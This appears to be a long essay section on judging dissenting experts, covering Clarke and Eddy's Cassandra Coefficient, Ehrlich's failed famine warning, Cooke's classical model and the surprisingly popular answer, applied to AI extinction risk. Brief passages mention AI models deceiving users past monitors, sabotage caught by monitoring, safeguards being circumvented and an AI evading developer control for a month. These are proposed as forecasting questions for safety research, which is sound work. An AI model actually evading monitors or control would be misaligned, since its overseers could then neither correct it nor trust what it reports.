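AI forecasters have short records, and much of what they disagree about has not happened yet. In other fields, many disputes between a minority and the mainstream are now settled. Some writers have therefore looked for traits shared by past dissenters who turned out to be right. Others have proposed finding people who were right in an old dispute and asking them about a new one.

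### The Cassandra Coefficient

In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters, but nobody believed her. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, use her name for experts who correctly warned of a disaster but were ignored by the authorities. Their book *Warnings* (2017) is based on such cases, and Clarke describes several in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University modelled storm surges and concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. A Japanese seismologist warned of a nuclear accident at Fukushima, and a Boston accountant warned that Bernard Madoff's fund would collapse. The book also covers warnings about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the 2008 financial crisis and the rise of the Islamic State.

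Clarke and Eddy derived 24 factors from these cases and grouped them under four headings. An analyst rates each heading high, medium, low or absent, and the ratings make up the "Cassandra Coefficient", according to a review in The Washington Times (2017). Garber (2017) writes in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for weighing the factors and rely on the analyst's judgement.

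| Heading | Some of the factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; the scale is too large to take in; people could do something about it |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they can't follow the technical data; the remedy conflicts with their ideology |
| The person giving the warning | Is a proven technical expert; argues from data; feels personally responsible; has an off-putting manner |
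| The critics | Have a career or money invested in the existing view; lack expertise themselves; say that now is not the time |

Clarke presents the factors as a way to tell in advance whether someone giving a warning is likely to be right or is a "Chicken Little". Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) instead describes the coefficient as a measure of the risk that decision-makers will ignore a warning. Most of the factors fit the second description better. If no agency is responsible for a danger, officials are more likely to overlook it, but the danger is no more likely to be real. Novelty may even count against a warning. People dismiss some real threats because nothing like them has happened before, but most of the unprecedented disasters people imagine never happen.

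A few factors do bear on whether the warning is true, above all the expertise of the person giving it and their use of data. Clarke told MIT News that Cassandras typically give their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake. Van Heerden had a storm-surge model that other experts could check.

Clarke and Eddy applied the coefficient to seven possible future disasters, including pandemics, asteroid impacts and AI. For AI, they chose Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Clarke told Big Think that Eddy had suggested starting with well-known people who were worried about AI but were not experts in it, such as Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Their concern persuaded Clarke to look for an expert who shared it, which led to Yudkowsky. This search excluded equally qualified people who thought the danger was small.

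In an article on the news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern-day Cassandra and leave the question open. They compare his situation to that of the engineers who warned, before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail. Many of the factors they consider fit Yudkowsky. Superintelligence would be new, its effects would be enormous, and no organisation can track every attempt to build it. They also call him divisive. But the engineers could show seals that hot gas had damaged on earlier flights, while Yudkowsky had no earlier superintelligence to examine. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that nobody could know which.

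Yudkowsky's coefficient would also have fallen since 2017, because Amodei, Hinton and many laboratory employees now voice similar concerns, which makes decision-makers less likely to ignore the warning. This doesn't affect how good his argument is.

### The same criteria on a warning that failed

Clarke and Eddy drew their factors from warnings that came true. Whether a factor separates true warnings from false ones also depends on how often it appears in the false ones. For example, if people who give false warnings are just as likely to be experts who argue from data, those traits don't help identify true warnings.

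An investor who reviewed the book, in *Book review*, has faced this problem in practice. One of the book's Cassandras foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008, but thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another. The reviewer ignores most of them because the prescient warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. The reviewer also scored the warnings about Madoff with the book's factors and concluded that they deserved fairly low priority, even though Clarke and Eddy had used that case to derive the factors.

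The book gives little attention to failed warnings, though it does mention the "population bomb". In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines did kill millions that decade, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but not hundreds of millions. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled, and food production per person has risen.

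The table compares the reviewer's ratings for Madoff with one possible set of ratings for Ehrlich, based on what people knew in 1968 and soon after.

| Heading | Madoff (true warning) | Ehrlich (false warning) | Reasons for Ehrlich's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Low | High | No famine had ever killed so many so quickly, and birth control was an available response |
| The decision-makers | Moderate | High | No government was responsible for the world's population, and the Pope rejected artificial contraception that same year |
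| The person | High | High | Ehrlich was a professor who argued from population figures and co-founded a campaign group |
| The critics | Low | Medium | Some leading critics had no training in ecology or farming |

Another analyst could lower some of Ehrlich's ratings, but it would be hard to bring them all below Madoff's. Ehrlich lacks one mark of a Cassandra, because people listened to him. His book sold about two million copies, and he was a frequent guest on American television. An analyst could mark him down for being popular, though that wouldn't make his warning false.

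Asking what Ehrlich was an expert in would have been more useful. He had studied butterfly populations, but his forecast depended on how much food farmers could grow, which plant breeders knew more about. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Ehrlich's warning deserves no credit for this, since the breeding work began in the 1940s and he had said that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths.

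The best-known dissenter on the other side was Julian Simon, a professor of business who argued that people would find ways round shortages. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and he won. Under Clarke and Eddy's criteria, a warning scores higher when a critic like Simon rejects it, because he wasn't an expert in the field. His win is also limited evidence for his view, because metal prices swing widely and Ehrlich would have won the same bet over many other ten-year periods.

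Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made the comparison that Clarke and Eddy left out. He used about thirty years of later evidence to judge 31 public alarms that an earlier researcher had collected, all raised between 1948 and 1971 about the health risks of technology. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were real and 13 were not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more reliable than those that appeared amid other health scares, but the amount of publicity made no difference.

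These criteria would have counted against Ehrlich, who wrote a campaigning book when others were also predicting famine, and against Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen and was right about the harm to wildlife. On AI, they count against MIRI, which campaigns, and give only limited support to Hinton, whose warnings are opinions rather than research results. But Mazur had only 31 cases, and scientists could test most of those hazards on animals or by comparing exposed and unexposed people. He also studied only alarms, so judging LeCun by the same method would require collecting past cases in which an expert called a technology safe and counting how often the expert was wrong.

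### The minority who kept working on neural networks

The closest precedent comes from AI research. A *neural network* is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and the US Navy told reporters that such machines would one day walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn some elementary distinctions, and most AI researchers concentrated on hand-written rules instead. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a method for training networks with several layers. It faded again in the 1990s, as researchers found other methods easier to use and often just as accurate.

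Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal were among the few who carried on. Most of the field changed its mind after a 2012 contest in which programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, failed on about 15% of the photographs. The runner-up, which used older methods, failed on about 26%.

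An outsider could have found some good signs before then. By the late 1990s, American banks were using one of LeCun's networks to read a substantial share of their cheques. The minority also blamed their slow progress on two specific limits, slow computers and small collections of examples, and anyone could see that both limits were easing. But neural networks had already disappointed people twice, and rival methods did as well on many tests. An outsider in 2005 could reasonably have thought the minority worth funding without thinking they were probably right. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research did fund them, through a small programme that Hinton led from 2004.

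Other researchers with similar qualities turned out to be wrong. Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the hand-built database of facts that Hanson favoured, in 1984 and worked on it for almost forty years. He was as able and persistent as Hinton, and he too had a reason to expect success later, once the database was large enough. An outsider looking for brilliant people with an unfashionable idea would have found both men. A public contest with an agreed score gave much better evidence of which idea worked, but no such contest exists for extinction risk.

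Even after the minority had won, they couldn't agree on what the technology would do. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could end humanity, while LeCun regards this as far-fetched. Suppose that being right about neural networks makes each of them 70% likely to be right about whether AI poses a serious danger, and that their opinions are independent. For someone who starts at even odds, Hinton's and Bengio's opinions each multiply the odds of serious danger by 7/3, and LeCun's divides them by 7/3:

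$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{7}{3}$$

The result is a 70% chance of serious danger, the same as if only one of the three had spoken. Because Hinton and Bengio have probably influenced each other, the true figure would be lower.

The 70% is an assumption, and someone who is right about a technology can still be wrong about its consequences. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was right that networks would become very good at reading images, but hospitals still train radiologists, whose work involves more than reading images.

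### Outsiders who solve posted problems

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied a much larger set of cases in which outsiders competed with specialists. Their data came from InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer a cash prize for a solution. Anyone can enter, and the company judges the entries without knowing who sent them. During the study, 26 companies posted 166 problems. The companies' own scientists had already tried to solve most of them, sometimes for years. Entrants solved 49, or about 30%.

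Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and asked, among other things, how close each problem was to their own expertise. People who choose to enter a contest may differ from those who don't, so the researchers first estimated what made someone submit a solution, such as the size of the prize and whether the problem required laboratory work. They then estimated what made a submission win, correcting for who chose to enter.

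Entrants were more likely to win the further a problem was from their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders succeed because they bring methods that specialists haven't tried. In one case they cite, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a company had taken for a chemistry problem. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this, reasoning that women may approach problems differently because the scientific establishment tends to exclude them. They also suggest that the women who entered may have been more certain of their solutions, and that many talented women had less opportunity than men to use their abilities elsewhere.

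The data don't show that outsiders are usually right. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, only 59 (about 6%) ever won. The companies had also posted problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, so the data leave out the many problems that specialists solve before anyone thinks of posting them. The outsiders were mostly trained scientists from neighbouring fields, and hardly comparable to someone with no scientific background.

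The contests work despite all the failures because the companies can test the entries. A company that wants a chemical to stabilise an enzyme can try each suggestion and keep the one that works. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare this with the British Parliament's 1714 prize for a way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with an accurate clock, which a ship's crew could test by sailing to a place whose position they knew.

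When the warning is of extinction, nobody can try out the suggestions and keep the best. A government that hears a thousand conflicting opinions about superintelligence has to decide which to act on before it knows who was right, and the one correct opinion doesn't help if nobody can identify it. Jeppesen and Lakhani limit their conclusion to problems with clear criteria for a solution.

Some parts of AI safety meet that condition. If a developer claims that a monitoring system catches every attempt by a model to deceive its users, an outsider can present an attempt that it misses, and the developer can rerun the test. Open contests with prizes should therefore be good at finding people with unusual and correct ideas about how particular safeguards fail. They would be just as good at finding sceptics who can show that an alarming experiment doesn't replicate.

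### The correct contrarian cluster

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky (2009) proposed looking at people's answers to other questions when nobody can check the question at hand yet. He suspects that some people are generally more willing than others to hold unpopular views. For example, someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Among people willing to hold unpopular views, he expects to find a smaller group who reject the majority view after careful thought and are therefore right more often.

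1. List many disputed views and ask ten thousand educated people about all of them.
2. Choose a few questions on which a minority is certainly right, to serve as anchors.
3. Find the people who answer the anchor questions correctly.
4. Compare their opinions on the open questions with those of other contrarians.

His anchors were that there is no God, that "zombies" physically identical to people but without consciousness are impossible, and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, meaning that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If people who gave these answers were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would take cold fusion more seriously. He had never heard of anyone running such a poll.

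The weak point is the choice of anchors, because physicists still disagree about many-worlds. A reader objected that people who can't follow the mathematics shouldn't be certain about it. The reply in the comments was that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be easy. But then whoever chooses the anchors must already know who is right. A physicist who rejected many-worlds could run the same poll and identify a different group as the correct contrarians. This is how Nguyen's runaway echo chambers arise. Another reader pointed out that people can adopt the anchor views to look clever once the anchors are public.

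Yudkowsky warned against relying on such methods. He prefers to judge the arguments and wrote that evidence about the people making them "should be spice, not meat". He knows of no stronger outside sign that a minority is right than a mainstream that has ignored its own experimental results for decades. But he immediately added, "I don't say anything like this about AI", and called it "not a plea I have use for myself".

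*Look for Lone Correct Contrarians* (Gram_Stone, 2016) describes an informal use of the idea. Gram_Stone, a LessWrong user, found an Amazon reviewer who held several views that are common on the site, including that people exaggerate the risks of nuclear power. Gram_Stone guessed that the reviewer probably already knew the community's ideas and sent an email. The reviewer replied and had already started one of Yudkowsky's books on a friend's recommendation. The guess was correct, so the same people do tend to hold these opinions, but it doesn't follow that the opinions are true, because people who read the same books will also share mistaken opinions.

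### A general factor of correctness

It would be better to judge people on disputes that evidence has since settled for nearly everyone. In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander asks whether people who are right about one controversy also tend to be right about unrelated ones, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. For example, archaeologists once thought that the Clovis people were the first inhabitants of the Americas, but now accept that others arrived earlier. If a general factor exists, an economist who believed in the earlier arrivals when that view was unpopular should be slightly more likely to be right about the economy.

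Alexander sees four difficulties. Someone who always agrees with the experts will usually be right, so the test should count only disagreements with them. The factor might just be intelligence or education. It might also separate only the worst reasoners from everyone else. A person with severe delusions will be wrong about many things, but that doesn't show that some people are unusually good at being right. Finally, the factor might just be calibration, which people can improve with practice.

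A single success would be weak evidence even if the factor exists. Suppose half of a group are good reasoners, who are right about 70% of contested questions, and the other half are right about 50%. A randomly chosen member then has a 60% chance of being right about a new question. If the member was right about one earlier question, the chance rises to 62%. If the member was right about nine out of ten, it rises to 69%. A person who is famous for one correct dissent is like the member with one earlier success. Hinton and LeCun are examples, if we count only their dissent on neural networks.

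A correct answer may also have come from a bad argument. One of Alexander's readers cites Aristotle, who proposed that there was land around the South Pole. In 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea, after explorers had sailed further and further south without finding any. Aristotle was right, but Flinders had much better evidence and would be the better person to ask about other unexplored seas.

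#### Does forecasting skill transfer?

Alexander looked for evidence in a survey of LessWrong readers, comparing a rough measure of each person's calibration with their opinions. Better-calibrated people were slightly more likely to believe in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and gave slightly higher estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe in the near future (0.08). A correlation of 0.08 means that the better calibrated of two randomly chosen people would give the higher estimate between 52% and 53% of the time. Alexander tested several opinions, and some weak correlations will appear by chance in any such search. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so the result may also not hold for people who don't read it.

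Alexander found the Good Judgment Project more promising. Its organisers, Tetlock among them, asked a few thousand volunteers to predict international events, and the same small group consistently did best. One member was a pharmacist who said she knew little about international affairs. Members of the group reportedly did as much as 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Alexander noted that all these predictions concerned international affairs, and he wanted to see the same people predict sports results, industry trends and global temperatures.

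The XPT later came close to that test, because its superforecasters had qualified largely by forecasting political and economic questions. Some of their skill seems to have carried over, since they roughly matched the specialists and easily outscored the educated public, though they may also have put in more effort than the public did. A good forecasting record on other subjects is a reason to trust someone over a layperson, but this evidence gives no reason to trust them over a specialist.

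The XPT tested the transfer of forecasting skill only between questions that would be settled within a few years. For that skill to help in forecasting extinction, it would have to carry over to a different subject and a much longer period. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run worry, which gives no sign of whether skilled forecasters should be more or less worried.

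### Contrarians as a group, and bad company

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a later LessWrong post, takes a much less hopeful view of the search. Its author had once found many contrarian arguments persuasive, such as Hanson's that most medicine does little for health, and had put the odds that COVID came from a laboratory at about two to one. After reading the other side in depth, the author concluded that the contrarian case had failed nearly every time. The post's explanation is that people enjoy reading clever attacks on things everybody values, so these spread quickly, while few people write or read long defences of what everybody already thought.

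The author chose the examples, and readers disputed several, including the account of Hanson's views. One reader pointed out that contrarians who are right and argue well tend to persuade people, and are then no longer called contrarians. For example, many psychologists now accept the once unusual opinion that small studies in their field are unreliable. Counting only today's contrarians misses these successes and makes dissenters look worse than they are. Concern about AI has also moved from the fringe towards the mainstream, but false ideas sometimes spread this way too.

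The philosophers Blanchard and Levy have argued that bad company sometimes counts against a belief, which is the counterpart to the assumption in Yudkowsky's method that good company counts in its favour. In one of their examples, Jo thinks that COVID lockdowns did more harm than good, then realises that most people who agree with her hold political views she despises. If their politics led them to that belief, Jo has some reason to suspect that a similar bias has influenced her. By contrast, a terrorist's belief that the sky is blue is no reason to doubt that it is, because that belief has nothing to do with his terrorism.

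Someone who is merely unreliable provides no evidence in either direction. If a person guesses coin tosses correctly half the time, betting against them is no better than betting with them. Believing the opposite of what someone says is worthwhile only if they are wrong *more* often than chance, and such people are rare. Even they help little when there are many possible answers. If someone who is always wrong predicts that a die will land on three, the other five numbers are all still possible.

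Jo may also be confusing evidence from who shares her belief with evidence from who rejects it. To know that mostly biased people share it, she must know that many other people reject it, and some of those are probably well informed. Their disagreement is a good reason to be less confident, whether or not the people who agree with her are biased.

Both sides of the AI risk debate have embarrassing allies. Some people who fear AI also plan to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of being revived, and some people who dismiss the danger sell AI products. Learning such things about an adviser can be a reason to give their opinion less weight. Suppose a layperson puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, raises it to 14% after hearing an engineer's warning, and then discovers that the engineer believes several absurd conspiracy theories. If the warning now seems worthless, the layperson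 should return to 10%, not go below it.

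## Experiments on finding the knowledgeable people in a group

Researchers have also put questions to whole groups and tested whether a formula can directly identify the members who know most. Some of these methods need questions with known answers, while others use only people's answers and their guesses about how everyone else will answer.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a form of performance weighting now called the *classical model*. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred expert panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

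Each panel answers the questions that the analyst cares about and also a set of *seed questions*. These ask for quantities from the experts' field that the experts don't know, but that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. If she is right about her own uncertainty, the true values will fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

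Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* the share of true values that fell into interval *i*, and *pᵢ* the share that should have done. The analyst calculates

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. (The result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability, a p-value, is the expert's *calibration score*. A score near 1 means that the true values fell about where the expert said they would, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor excuse.

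An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an *information score*. If the analyst treats all values in the plausible range as equally likely beforehand, the score for one question is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where *rᵢ* is the fraction of the plausible range that interval *i* takes up. Narrower ranges score higher. The expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the best-scoring combination of experts.

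Suppose two experts predict what percentage of the problems a new AI model will solve on each of ten tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert uses the same three numbers for every test. Expert A says 25, 50 and 75, and expert B says 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Results below the lowest number | 1 | 2 |
| Results between the lowest and the middle | 4 | 3 |
| Results between the middle and the highest | 5 | 2 |
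| Results above the highest number | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 94% | 6% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The two experts made the same best guess every time. B gets almost no weight because half of the results fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine in ten. B's ranges are three times as informative, but that can't make up for a calibration score almost fifty times lower. In real panels, too, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several powers of ten. The classical model therefore mainly finds people who judge their own uncertainty accurately. A dissenter whose best guess is the closest to the truth will still get little weight if they are too sure of it.

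### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 panels from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Each had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions. They compared performance weights with *equal weights*, a plain average of all the experts' probability distributions. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 panels, and by a factor of 3.4 on average. (The score is again calibration multiplied by information, this time for the combined forecast.)

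That comparison makes performance weights look better than they are, because it tests them on the same questions used to set them. A fair test would use the questions the panels were called to answer, but analysts mostly consult experts about things nobody can observe. None of the 33 panels has had its main questions answered, and only two of the 45 earlier ones have. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The average gain was a factor of 1.4, much smaller than in the first comparison.

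Even that gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore prefer equal weights. The gain also varied between panels. In a panel on the effectiveness of surgery, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions were used to set them.

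Other researchers had earlier found less benefit from performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Using the same method, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 panels, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

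Colson and Cooke answer that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a question always shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about it. Over ten tosses, this makes the combined forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

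The bias is real, and it should also affect the 80% test to some extent, so the true advantage may be larger than 1.4. But a panel with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, which is too few to measure calibration well. Cooke also invented the model he is testing. Performance weights probably help somewhat in most cases, but most of the threefold gain seems to come from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them.

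### How few experts carry the weight

In these panels, only a minority of experts were good at stating their uncertainty. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) found that only 87 of 320 experts, all established in their fields, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. A single expert received all the weight in 13 or 15 of the 33 panels, depending on the version of the model.

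One of the panels estimated how much damage ships had done by carrying foreign species into the Great Lakes. Its nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as how much fish commercial boats would land that year. Two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. The expert with the most weight gave the widest ranges of the nine. The expert with the narrowest ranges had by far the worst calibration score, below one in a hundred million. Equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.04, and performance weights gave 0.93, though this was measured on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

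An expert can get zero weight without having done badly. Often the best expert's ranges already cover what the others would add, so including them would only make the forecast vaguer. Still, most experts did do badly, and outsiders could not have identified them by reputation. When experts rated each other, their ratings matched years of experience and publication records but not performance on the seed questions. Cooke said in *Resources* that good forecasting isn't associated with citations or status either.

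Luck could also make a few experts stand out. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this by randomly scrambling panels in data covering 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They concluded that chance alone could not produce such large differences between experts. They also compared ways of reaching a single best estimate, and averaging the experts' best guesses was the worst. Combining their full ranges with equal weights improved on it by 46%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from asking people for ranges instead of single numbers, which a survey of AI researchers could do without any seed questions.

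### Seed questions for AI risk

Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge seed questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer those no better than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they do in their own field. For AI risk, seed questions could ask about failures of control in systems that developers are about to test:

- In what percentage of test runs will the next model from a named laboratory leave its permitted scope?
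- What percentage of planted sabotage attempts will a given monitoring system catch?
- How many days after a new safeguard is released will somebody publish a way round it?

As with any track record, the answers shouldn't all depend on one fact. The calibration score is calculated as if misses were independent. Suppose all ten answers depend on how fast AI improves, and an expert sets her upper limits honestly, leaving a 5% chance of faster progress. If that faster progress comes, all ten answers will be above her limits, and her calibration score will be less than one in a trillion. She would lose all her weight because of a single outcome, even though she had given it a reasonable probability.

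Another difficulty is that extinction is a single event with a probability, p(doom), and not a quantity for which an expert can give three numbers, like the cost of a fishery's decline. The panel would have to estimate related quantities, such as how many years will pass before an AI system evades its developers' control for a month, and somebody would then have to turn those answers into a probability of extinction. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and LeCun is about that last step.

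It is also unclear whether skill on the seed questions would carry over to questions about AI risk. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens consider the toxicity of a new substance in people an ideal subject for expert judgement, because scientists have related measurements, such as its effects on animals. They consider the behaviour of a god unsuitable, because no relevant measurements exist. People disagree about whether tests on today's models are informative about superintelligence in the way that tests on animals are informative about people. Some outcomes that matter for AI risk, such as a government's response to a dangerous AI, also depend heavily on human behaviour. Granger Morgan, who studies expert judgement, warns that for such outcomes there may be no predictive expertise to find.

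Analysts could at least measure how quickly the skill fades. They could weight experts by their answers to questions about one generation of AI models, then test those weights on the next two generations. If the experts who did best on the first generation were no better than average two generations later, there would be little reason to trust them on superintelligence. A lasting lead would strengthen the case for trusting them but would not prove it.

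Giving one person so much weight would be a problem even if the skill carried over. Worried and unworried people made similar short-run predictions in the XPT, so the best scorer might have a p(doom) of 50% or 0.1%. In nearly half of Cooke's panels, the best scorer's opinion would have become the panel's answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Seed questions help only if someone can supply suitable ones. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a method that doesn't require questions with known answers. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This *surprisingly popular answer* can be one that only a minority gave.

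Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is large and historic. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this also know that many others will get it wrong.

The researchers illustrate the logic with two possible worlds. In a world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people would say yes. In the actual world, where it isn't, 60% do. Suppose people know both percentages but not which world they are in, start at even odds, and treat their own answer as evidence. Someone who says yes should then put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60% and predict that 78% of people will say yes. Someone who says no should put the chance at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than predicted.

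Weighting votes by confidence can't achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two invented questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They chose the starting odds and the percentages so that both questions produce the same votes and the same confidence.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say yes | 67% | 67% |
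| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions produce the same votes and confidence but different predictions, so a rule that uses only votes and confidence cannot get both right.

The researchers also prove that the method always chooses the best answer in light of the available evidence, provided that

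- people know how common each answer would be in each possible world, and share the same starting odds;
- each person's evidence is a separate draw, like a toss of the same biased coin;
- an answer is more common in the world where it is correct than in the world where it isn't;
- people reason by the rules of probability and report honestly;
- the group is large.

#### How it did in tests

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items of four kinds. Three groups answered 50 questions about state capitals, and people recruited online answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 photographs showed harmless or malignant skin lesions. Art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer.

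The gain varied widely by topic. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that the vote would split almost evenly, which left the method few chances to overturn the majority. On the 290 items where the researchers also measured confidence, the method made 24% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the most confident supporters, but that difference could have been due to chance.

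The artwork experiment most resembles a disagreement about a rare catastrophe. People know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call a particular work expensive even when they see signs of quality. A professional looking at a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority vote of professionals placed it there only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so counting their votes in effect allowed for it once per voter. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive, instead of 50%.

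Something similar could happen with AI risk. If a hundred researchers each see a different worrying sign, but all start by assuming that new technologies almost never kill everyone, most may conclude that the danger is small. Counting them as a hundred independent votes would count the shared assumption a hundred times. The opposite could happen in a group that starts by assuming superintelligence will be lethal. Each member might have private reasons for doubt, yet most might still conclude that the danger is great.

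### A minority that is sure and wrong

People who believe in a conspiracy theory also know that most others disagree with them, so the method can pick a fringe view that is wrong. Suppose 10% of researchers wrongly believe that AI will certainly kill everyone, and they correctly predict that 10% will agree with them. The other 90% rarely meet such people and predict 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, and because the actual share is higher, the method picks the mistaken minority's answer.

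Under the conditions of the proof, a false belief can't be more popular than people predict. Suppose 10% of people hold a false belief, and 30% would hold it if it were true. People who know both percentages but are unsure which applies will all predict a share from 10% to 30%. The actual share is 10%, so it can't be higher than they predict. The result depends on whether more people hold the belief than one would expect if it were false, so a minority gains no advantage from knowing it is a minority.

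The reply depends on people knowing roughly how many would hold the belief if it were false. For state capitals they have some idea, because they have seen how often people mistake a famous city for the capital. Nobody has seen how many researchers would fear extinction if AI were safe, or how many would dismiss the risk if AI were deadly, so people probably base their predictions on their colleagues' opinions. The result then mostly shows whether the dissenters are more or less well known than one would expect from their numbers.

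Errors in predicting other people's answers can favour either side. At a conference of AI safety researchers, the surprisingly popular answer might be that the danger is negligible, because the sceptics there keep quiet and everyone underestimates their number. Dissenters who live among like-minded people may overestimate their own support, as the strongest believers in AI risk did in the XPT, and this makes their answer less popular than predicted. Respondents who find the prediction too hard and write 50% push the result towards the majority. In the example of the mistaken 10%, if a fifth of all respondents did this, the average prediction of the minority's share would rise to about 13%, above the actual 10%, and the majority answer would win.

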